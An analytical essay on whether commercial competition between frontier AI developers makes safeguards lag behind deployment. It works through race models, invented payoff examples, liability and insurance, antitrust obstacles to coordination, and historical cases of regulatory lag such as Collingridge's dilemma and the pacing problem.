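# Commercial incentives, late safeguards for AI, and what AI practitioners owe in response

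## The argument and how to test it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete to release more capable systems. Many of their critics, and some of their own staff, argue that this competition puts AI into use faster than governments and other institutions can make it safe. The argument resembles the standard economic account of pollution. A factory owner who pollutes a river keeps the profit while people downstream suffer the harm, so the owner has little reason to stop unless a tax or law provides one. Economists call a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction an externality.

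The argument about AI has five steps. Deployment means putting an AI system into use, whether by the public, by customers or inside the company that built it. A safeguard is anything that prevents or repairs harm from AI.

1. A company gains by deploying AI early, because early products win customers, revenue and investment.
2. Much of the harm falls on people who neither build nor buy the system, so the company has little reason to count it.
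3. A company that holds a product back for more testing loses ground to rivals that do not.
4. Lawmakers need evidence before they act, and then they need time.
5. Safeguards therefore come after deployment, and people bear the harm in between.

Some who accept all five steps also claim that practitioners therefore have duties of their own. Practitioners here means the engineers, scientists and research managers who are paid to build, test or deploy AI.

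### Who makes the argument

The most widely reviewed version of the argument is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which over 100 experts contributed and which makes no policy recommendations. The report describes a possible "mismatch between company incentives and socially optimal levels of AI risk mitigation". The socially optimal level is the amount of precaution worth taking when everyone's gains and losses count, including the company's.

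Some invented figures show how a company's interests can differ from society's. Suppose another month of testing would cost a company $10 million and prevent $50 million of harm, of which the company would have borne only $2 million through lawsuits and lost business. Society would gain $40 million from the test, but the company would lose $8 million. If a rival released its own model that month and took customers worth $30 million, the company's loss would grow to $38 million, though most of the extra loss would be the rival's gain.

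Bengio and colleagues expect the mismatch to be worst where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Their example is AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm from a product they never bought. On the fourth step, they say that AI capabilities improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. However, they do not treat all delay as failure. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave people exposed to harm.

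The legal scholar Noam Kolt made much the same case, more bluntly, in a law review article. He argues that leading laboratories underinvest in safety because they are under pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to pay for the social harm their systems cause. He observes that nobody asks civil engineers for "safe bridges", because safety is already part of building a bridge, whereas AI developers tend to leave it until afterwards. As evidence, he cites a finding that only about two percent of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. That is a rough indicator at best, since it leaves out safety work that companies do but don't publish.

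Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, goes further when he speaks for himself. At a 2026 summit in Copenhagen, he said that companies race even when well-meaning people lead them, because for them it is "a question of survival", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*. On this account, an executive who would prefer to wait still releases the product, because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the market.

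Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), economists who are wary of regulation, agree in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that firms will race to market regardless of safety if they can keep the rewards of being first without paying for the damage. But they point out that an inventor also creates benefits for later inventors without being paid for them, so an unregulated market may produce too little innovation as well as too little caution. In the invented example, if the month's delay cost other people $60 million in benefits, the test would leave society $20 million worse off. The second step of the argument is therefore sound, but it does not establish how much delay is worthwhile.

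### The companies and their investors

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Google DeepMind can draw on its parent company's profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside investors to pay for computing power. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on scaling up AI will exceed $7 trillion over five years. Mills also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are under pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations as they prepare to sell shares to the public.

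Anthropic does not need investors to cover this year's bills, but only fast-growing revenue or a great deal more capital can pay for the roughly $800 billion of computing power it has committed to. The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC* reports that a $65 billion funding round valued the company at just under $1 trillion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still holds $131 billion of it, and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems.

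Anthropic's legal form gives it some room to resist commercial pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. The directors may lawfully give up some profit for safety, but they might choose not to when a rival is gaining on them. Mowshowitz also reads the share structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

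The same prospectus illustrates whom existing law protects. Securities law requires a company to warn people who might buy its shares, and Anthropic warns them that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", a line that Kornbluh (2026) singles out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company tells everyone else little about the risks they face, and wants a second prospectus written for the public.

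### Legal and social safeguards

Legal safeguards are statutes, regulators and liability (the duty to compensate people for harm). California's BOT Act of 2018, an early example, restricts the use of AI to communicate with people about sales or elections unless the user discloses that an AI is involved. Social safeguards include professional norms, insurance, public understanding and support for people whom AI has harmed. For example, Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, banned all answers written by ChatGPT soon after the chatbot appeared. Kolt recounts that the forum's managers had found that these answers looked reliable but were often wrong, and that there were too many to check one by one.

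The forum needed no legislature and could act quickly, but its ban covered only one website. Other social safeguards may also be too limited. Anthropic warns investors that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Measuring only how late the law is would miss some early protection of this kind, but counting every norm and policy as protection would overstate how much there is.

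### A weak form and a strong form

People who make the argument often shift between two conclusions. The weaker one is that safeguards lag behind deployment by default but can catch up, given political effort. The stronger one is that safeguards must lag as long as private companies compete for profit, that is, under capitalism.

Most of the prominent advocates hold the weak form, whatever their tone. After his remark about survival, Bengio called for democratically made rules that bind every company equally, which would be pointless if the strong form were true. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that voters will create pressure as AI disrupts their lives, and that the current lack of American regulation "cannot withstand" it. The critics Mills describes are closer to the strong form, because they believe the money behind faster AI will always outweigh the case for safety.

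The five steps alone do not establish the strong form, because they describe incentives, and a law that arrives early enough can change incentives. Getting from "usually" to "must" requires the further assumption that companies will always be able to block or outpace lawmakers and regulators, or that governments will refuse to restrain their own companies for fear of other countries. Bengio and colleagues report that governments face a trade-off between advancing domestic AI and imposing safety measures that could slow it. But two states with no private companies could race each other in the same way, so national rivalry is poor evidence about capitalism.

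Even the weak form is only slightly reassuring if the technology changes quickly enough. McGuire cites two studies in which the capabilities of leading models doubled about every four months from 2024. At that rate, a law that took three years to pass would apply to systems about 500 times (nine doublings) more capable than those its drafters had in mind. Delays that people tolerated with older technologies might therefore be intolerable with AI, although greater capability does not translate directly into danger.

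Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what safety problems arose while they built a model and how it performed in internal tests, and that much of this information never reaches outsiders. Until the law catches up, staff may therefore be among the few people who can see a danger in time. The claim about practitioners also needs a moral principle that turns this ability into an obligation, and people disagree about who has that obligation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that employees who help scale up AI "are doing something wrong". In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from the launch of the safety report, Bengio instead says the next move is up to policymakers.

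The strong form also makes the practitioner's position harder. If competition makes any one company's caution ineffective, it will probably do the same to one employee's, and replaceability (the degree to which someone else would do the work if a given person refused) becomes a serious objection. An engineer might still have reason not to take part, but could hardly expect refusing to change the outcome.

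### The main kinds of dissent

Bryan and Teodoridis make the most developed objection, that early rules can miss their target or block research that would have led to safer designs. They add that the market may produce some safety without being required to, since companies competing to sell better coding assistants may end up making AI more controllable. Others, among whom Mills includes President Trump, rely on civil or criminal liability to punish companies whose products are unsafe. Bengio and colleagues doubt that courts can easily trace a harm to one design choice when developers, application builders and users all contributed to it. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports other critics' fears that regulation will stifle innovation while China presses ahead. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) agrees that safeguards are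 falling behind but opposes indiscriminate limits on capability because they would hold back medicine and science too much. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) concedes that slowing the race may be impossible but argues that oversight doesn't have to wait for the industry's permission.

### Four dates

Much of this disagreement is about timing. Regulatory lag, which legal scholars also call the "pacing problem", is the time between wide deployment of a technology and binding, enforced rules for it. It can be measured using four dates.

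*Wide deployment* is the point at which a technology reaches a large public or most of a trade, which may be long after its invention. But OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by Kolt's account it had 100 million users within two months.

*Documented harm* is the first public record, such as a study, court filing or incident report, that links the technology to an injury or loss. Running totals are less useful here because they grow with the number of users and of people filing reports, as well as with the danger. Wray cites one such total from Stanford University's AI Index, in which documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025.

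*Binding rule* is the day on which legal duties that address the harm begin to apply, which may be years after legislators pass the law. A law can come early and still not address the harm. California's BOT Act came four years before ChatGPT, and Bryan and Teodoridis found that the European Union's first draft of its AI Act, from 2021, ran to over 100 pages without using the term "large language model", the kind of system on which ChatGPT runs. The date could also be earlier than the first rule written for AI, because contract, criminal and injury law already applied to AI companies.

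*First enforcement* is the first fine, order or judgment against a company under that rule. A long wait for it can mean that the regulator is weak or that companies are obeying, and we can tell which only from the details of the case.

The two forms of the argument predict different patterns in these dates. If the strong form is right, no competitive market economy has ever put an effective binding rule in place before wide deployment, so a single clear exception would refute it. The weak form predicts that rules do come, though usually late, and that harm falls once someone enforces them.

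## How competition weakens the case for caution

A company may neglect safety because other people would bear most of the harm, or because a rival would win the market while it waited. Either pressure can exist without the other. A monopolist can ignore harm to outsiders, and companies that would suffer in a disaster can still risk one to keep up with their rivals.

### Harm to outsiders and the rewards of winning

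Even without a law, a company has a commercial reason to prevent some of the harm it causes. If a coding assistant deletes its users' files, they will switch to another. But if the assistant helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have been a customer, so it may have no business to withdraw. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces encourage companies to take care over small risks and accidents to customers, but do too little to make them guard against catastrophes that harm other people.

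Competition worsens this problem most in a winner-take-most market, where the leading company earns far more than the runner-up even if its product is only slightly better or earlier. Software markets often work this way. A program is expensive to write, but supplying each additional copy costs almost nothing, so the company with the most customers can spend the most on the next version. Frontier AI also has a high initial cost. Bengio and colleagues report that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

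It is less clear that an early lead in AI lasts. Each extra chatbot user adds computing costs, customers can switch models fairly easily, and several companies still compete at the frontier. But believing that a lead will last is enough to make companies race for it. Anthropic has warned investors that it will lose to rivals without recursive self-improvement, which suggests that at least one company believes this.

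### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically, with *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c − s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

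A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, the other teams get *1 − e*, where *e* is their "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When the maximum capability, μ, is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

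Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *se* to it, because it gains *e* whenever the AI works. The added risk lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*, since its lower safety matters only if it wins. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

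Under the formula, a crowded race is dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts, while a shortcut still improves its chances by as much as it would with fewer teams.

When teams know only their own capability, stronger teams take more precautions, and weaker ones take more risks to compensate. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/(*en − e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

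If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can catch up only by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ. Doing so is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), the runner-up's expected payoff from letting the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The leader therefore chooses no more safety than Δ/*e*. If enmity is at its maximum of 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

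With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams and extra knowledge both increase the danger here, but there are exceptions. When skill matters much more than shortcuts and teams know only their own capability, extra teams make the race safer. At μ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take shortcuts and a weak team seldom beats four others. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. Less enmity always lowers the risk, and halving it would cut the 60% in the table to 20%.

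Nobody has measured enmity or μ for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also has no customers, courts or regulators, and it treats every precaution as a handicap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another simplifying assumption, that a disaster hurts all the teams equally. This assumption makes the result more striking, because the winner takes the risk even though it cannot shift the harm onto outsiders.

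Later models support parts of the result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to use a dangerous military technology, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In this model, firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

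### An example with two companies

In an invented example, two equally matched companies are each about to release a model, and each can delay for more testing. The example includes revenue, lawsuits and harm to the public, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

- Winning the market is worth 70 more than coming second.
- Each company has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice. A company that delays alone has a 30% chance.
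- A delay costs a company 2 in revenue and cuts the risk that its model causes an accident from 4% to 1%.
- An accident costs society 2,000, and the company responsible pays 5% of that, or 100.

A company that delays alone lowers its chance at the 70 by 20 percentage points, an expected loss of 14, and loses another 2 in revenue. It saves 3 because its risk of having to pay 100 falls by three percentage points, so overall it is 13 worse off than if both had raced. If both delay, their chances at the 70 stay the same, and each saves 3 and loses 2 in revenue, which leaves it 1 better off. A company that races while its rival delays gains 14. The table shows the result for one company, compared with both racing.

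| | Rival races | Rival delays |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 0 | +14 |
| Company delays | −13 | +1 |

Whatever its rival does, the company is 13 better off if it races. Both therefore race, although both would prefer a joint delay. This is a prisoner's dilemma. For society, each delay prevents 60 of expected harm at a cost of 2, because the 14 only moves from one company to the other. Two delays would leave society 116 better off, not counting any loss to users from receiving benefits later.

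A company with a rival would delay alone only if it bore more than about 27% of the harm, because the delay costs it 16 and prevents 60 of harm. A company with no rival would lose only the 2 in revenue, so it would delay if it bore more than 3.3%. At the 5% in the example, a monopolist would delay and a competitor would not. Below 3.3%, even a monopolist would release at once.

People may not calculate like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the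 group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was about as common at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%. The most robust pattern was that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind encourages unsafe play, was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for both patterns after their predictions had failed, so both findings need a new test. The game provides evidence about rivalry but not about externalities, because no outsiders could be hurt in it.

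### Agreeing to wait

The two companies in the example could each gain 1 by agreeing to delay, but each could then gain another 13 by secretly breaking the agreement. The agreement would need a penalty above 13 to hold, or above 26 if only half of all breaches were discovered. Repeated dealings might help, because a company that cheated would lose its rival's cooperation later. But with 13 to gain at once and only 1 to lose in each later round, this threat deters cheating only if there is always at least a 93% chance of another round.

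The companies also have little reason to negotiate a joint delay. Together they would receive 2 of the 116 that society gains from it. If they bore less than 3.3% of the harm, they would not want the agreement.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, fix prices or divide up a market, and a joint delay is an agreement between competitors to hold back their products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if they would win. In joint guidelines in effect from 2000 until 2024, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission acknowledged that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers may benefit. In 2024 Anthropic asked the government for guidance on which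 kinds of safety cooperation were lawful.

The law has not prevented all cooperation. Felstead notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have voluntarily agreed to share information. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold carries more legal risk because, unlike these activities, it requires companies to withhold a product.

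Felstead proposes clearer guidance from regulators and legislation based on existing American frameworks for information sharing and joint research. An exemption would need narrow limits, because outsiders may not be able to tell a pause for safety from one meant to keep prices high. It would be harder to abuse if it covered only pauses that followed a specified test result and an outsider checked that result.

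Mergers raise the same difficulty in a stronger form. Armstrong and colleagues think the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare under some conditions. But in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Bengio told the journalist Garrison Lovely that antitrust laws exist for a reason, and that economic power from AI could easily turn into political power.

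### Liability, insurance and direct rules

Liability applies to each company separately, so it works without an agreement between them. In the example, a law that made the responsible company pay at least $533 million of the $2 billion in harm would make it delay, even if its rival did not.

The company must be able to pay, though. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its assets are too small to cover what a court might order. If the company in the example owned only $300 million, it could never bear more than 15% of the harm, whatever the law required, and it would still race. The same would be true of a trillion-dollar company that caused a catastrophe costing several trillion. Trout adds that overconfidence is common in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups, and overconfident founders may discount the risk of a lawsuit. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives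 another reason for doubt, since raising the players' own maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. Companies with lawyers and accountants may respond more consistently than people playing a game, but the experiment cannot show whether they do.

Compulsory insurance could help with judgment-proof companies, which can't pay for all the harm they cause, because the insurer would have the money to pay and a reason to demand precautions. Its effect depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the company is liable for all the harm and the insurer covers all of it. If the premium matched the expected harm, the company would pay 80 if it raced and 20 if it delayed. Delaying alone would save 60 in premiums and leave it 44 better off. If the insurer charged every company the same premium, delaying alone would save nothing in premiums and cost the company 16, more than it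 would without insurance. If the law still made the company liable for only 5% of the harm, the two premiums would be 4 and 1 and the company would race as before, so compulsory insurance works only alongside substantial liability.

Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard it creates. Insurers can charge riskier clients more, monitor them, make them pay part of each loss and refuse cover to those who ignore safety standards. But insurers also compete, and some have underpriced cover to win business or have encouraged clients to treat safety as box-ticking.

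Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement for the few major developers to insure against catastrophes with one specialised insurer. Ideally, the developers would own this insurer as a mutual, so each would help pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to watch their precautions. Trout works for a company that insures AI and would probably benefit from more demand for such cover, though Trout says the company did not fund the research.

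The law could also require both companies to delay, as drug regulators require trials from every manufacturer. Each company in the example would be better off by 1, and neither would have to trust the other. But the regulator would need to know that the delay was worthwhile, whereas liability leaves that judgement to the company, which knows its own product best. A windfall clause, by which companies promise to give away part of any extreme profits, would make winning less valuable, but at 5% liability the value of winning would have to fall from 70 to below 5 before either company would delay alone.

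### Forces that favour caution

Competition can also reward care. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can make choices that are sensible for each company dangerous for everyone, but adds that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

A bank or hospital may prefer a well-tested model to one released a month earlier. In the two-company example, such customers would change the result only if waiting lowered the company's chance of winning by less than about 1.4 percentage points, instead of 20. Reliability would have to make up for nearly all the lost time. That is plausible when testing fixes faults that customers notice, but much less plausible when it reduces dangers to other people.

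Reputation can give a company more reason for caution, because customers may abandon it if its product hurts someone else. If an accident would drive away business worth another $433 million, the company would be risking $533 million in all, and it would delay even if its rivals did not. But companies also share a reputation. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and argues that it would damage the whole industry. One careless company could therefore ruin the reputation of its careful rivals, which gives each of them less reason to pay for caution.

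Fear of a public backlash has a similar weakness, because if voters demand strict rules after an accident, careful and careless companies will probably face the same ones. That fear may still lead companies to support common standards, since each would benefit if the others were careful. There is also some evidence that caution can spread. In the experiment, players were more likely to switch to the safe option if their rival had just chosen it. Anthropic hopes for this kind of response when it speaks of a "race to the top".

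### What experts expect from the race

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI, including competition. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their minds. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

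Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The study defined the risk from competition as a race between AI developers or "state-like actors" that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

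The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from this race at 16.6% on average (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments carried on as before. They rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with the two other highest-rated risks, dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. If companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimated chance of catastrophe from the race fell to about 7%, while the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell only from 21.5% to 12%. The experts may regard competition as comparatively easy to fix, although the question did not specify any measures and they may have imagined different ones.

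These figures are opinions and are probably biased upwards. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five most common answers. The experts also put the chance of a catastrophe from concentrated power at 18.0%, slightly above the figure for competition, which is a reason to be wary of reducing competition through mergers.

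For nearly all the risks, the study's experts also rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable. They typically rated AI developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, because developers face lawsuits, damage to their reputations and action by regulators. Yet they gave the most responsibility for prevention to developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments and other rule-makers. As in the two-company example, the experts saw developers as bearing some of the harm, but less than the people they put at risk.

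### Capitalism or competition

Lovely, the journalist who interviewed Bengio, blames capitalism. Lovely's 2024 cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, warns that some of the world's richest men may be deciding humanity's fate. Lovely's summary in the newsletter Obsolete, *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, sets out the economic argument. Most of the money spent on AI goes into making it more capable, autonomous and profitable. An AI that could do any job would be an employer's ideal worker, because it would need no wages or breaks and could not join a union. The more valuable such a system became, the harder it would be for anyone to restrain its owners.

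In the later book *Obsolete*, Lovely argues that AI companies want to build machines that produce labour itself, so that the owners of capital gain while other people lose their jobs. Lovely objects to what the companies choose to build as well as how fast they build it, so a slower race or a safer product would not resolve the objection.

However, unsafe technology can have causes other than capitalism. The Soviet Union had no private arms companies competing for customers, but it built nuclear and biological weapons and had serious accidents, including an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and the Chernobyl reactor explosion in 1986. Rivalry with another state, or pressure from above to meet a target, can evidently make people careless without any profit motive.

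Defenders of Lovely's view can reply that the leading AI developers are corporations. A government has to weigh growth and military strength against stability and public support, while a company can concentrate on profit and leave others to deal with the damage. Private ownership probably also speeds up AI, because investors who expect to keep the returns have a stronger reason to pay for computing power than officials who don't. Capitalism may therefore make the race faster and influence what it produces, even though other systems could also have started one.

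Bengio's position lies between these views. He told Lovely that capitalism can encourage useful innovation but ignores externalities if left to itself. He saw two solutions: rules that bind every company, or public laboratories that work for the common good. A public laboratory would have less reason to put profit before safety. But if it simply joined the race, it would add a competitor, which increases the danger in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can help in some conditions.

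Public ownership would not end rivalry between states. The two-company example also applies to two governments if military or political advantage replaces profit. A government might count all 2,000 of the harm from an accident, which would normally be enough to make it delay alone. But if it feared its rival so much that winning was worth 500 instead of 70, it would lose 102 and gain only 60 by delaying alone, so it would race. It would do so whenever winning was worth more than 290, even though it counted all the harm.

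The outcome changes again if an accident would be bad enough. With harm of 20,000, a delay would save 600, and a government that counted all of it would wait whatever its rival did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its model, the harm from losing control of such a system can exceed the value of winning, and the paper argues that self-interest could then lead countries to a moratorium. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, also finds that racing is not inevitable. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

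But governments may disagree about how large the danger is, and a government that doubts the danger will keep racing. Bengio suggested to Lovely that countries with common safety standards could form a club, trade freely with one another and put up barriers against AI products from everyone else. A country that raced ahead would then lose customers abroad, so it would have less to gain.

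## Why law follows technology, and what older industries show

Rules that bind every company would remove much of the reason to race, but governments usually make them late. Someone must first notice a harm and trace it to a product. Researchers must then establish how serious it is and what would reduce it. After that, legislators must pass a law, officials must write the detailed rules, and inspectors or courts must enforce them.

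Any of these stages can take days or decades. In 1937 American doctors needed only a few weeks to connect a group of deaths with a new liquid medicine, because the patients fell ill soon after taking it. Lead from car exhausts damaged the brains of millions of children, but so slightly that no single child looked ill enough for a doctor to investigate.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a general reason for the delay. A government can easily change the course of a new technology but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built businesses and habits around the technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote Collingridge's conclusion that by then "control has become costly and slow". A city could have kept cars off most of its streets in 1900 at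 little expense, but fifty years later its suburbs, shops and jobs depended on them.

Collingridge thought some control was possible. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list include keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that tolerate mistakes. For example, many small power stations are easier to replace one by one than a few huge ones.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it milder than Collingridge feared. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel, so chemists can predict its emissions before it goes on sale. In such cases, regulators tend to start late and then catch up. As the pollution grows, its defenders find it harder to call the problem trivial, and engineers make the controls cheaper.

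The worst delays followed discoveries that something apparently harmless was dangerous. In the 1970s, for example, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in many refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. According to the article, technologies that are hard to define, such as AI, are also likely to cause trouble. When one label covers many different products, a rule for all of them will probably restrict some harmless ones and miss some dangerous ones.

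### The pacing problem

Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if technology advanced slowly, but legal scholars who write about the pacing problem add that law is falling further behind. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) argues that technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts slow down. Legislators deal with only a few subjects each session, often those in the headlines, and may not return to a subject for decades. American agencies must produce more and more analysis to defend each rule in court, which lawyers call ossification. Courts follow precedent, and one case can last for years. In 2001 the judges in the Microsoft antitrust case complained that they were assessing conduct from six years earlier, which seemed "like an eternity in the computer industry".

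The evidence that technology is accelerating is stronger than the evidence that law is slowing down. To show that law is slowing down, Marchant and colleagues rely largely on expert quotations and on examples they call anecdotal, and they acknowledge that scholars dispute the extent of ossification. Even the figures for technology, such as counts of patents and transistors, measure activity rather than danger.

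A government could respond by making rules faster or by slowing the technology down. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) mainly recommends faster rules but warns against dismissing a slowdown. Marchant and colleagues consider a slowdown highly unlikely for any technology with great economic or military value. That may be true of research, but governments already slow the deployment of some very valuable products. No American company may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, however much money the company loses while waiting.

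### Ignorance, slow procedure and industry influence

A rule may come late because nobody knew about the harm, because officials knew but spent years on ordinary procedure, or because companies used money or political influence to hold it back. Commercial incentives are directly to blame only in the last case. To tell which happened, we can ask what independent scientists believed at the time, whether a bill already existed, and who was working against it.

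The causes can overlap, because a company can prolong ignorance by not testing its product or by paying for research that makes a settled question seem open. Scientists had known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes most of the later controversy to interests that opposed controls. Uncertainty can also help an industry even if nobody lies. In fisheries, according to the same article, nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely take, and politicians under pressure tend to accept the more optimistic estimate.

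A company may also grow so fast that regulators hesitate to stop it. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* describes this "too-big-to-ban" strategy, sometimes called Travis's law after Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber. The company enters a market where the law is unclear or hostile, wins many customers, and then uses them to lobby for rules that suit it.

Companies can continue to influence regulation after a law has passed. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. In a classic 1971 account, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because they can turn it to their own benefit. A rule may be worth millions of dollars to each of a few companies and only a few cents to each member of the public, so the companies lobby much harder. Officials also depend on companies for technical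 information, and some hope to work for them later.

Capture can produce too much regulation as well as too little. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American air fares and routes from 1938, and it admitted no new major airline before Congress deregulated the industry forty years later. The established airlines faced less competition, and passengers paid higher fares as a result.

### Deregulating to win a race

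Companies and politicians also argue that safety rules would help a foreign rival. This argument has merit, because a country that slows down alone can fall behind. If the rival is hostile and would use its lead to threaten other countries, people might be safer if their own country developed AI quickly under light regulation than if it developed AI carefully and finished second.

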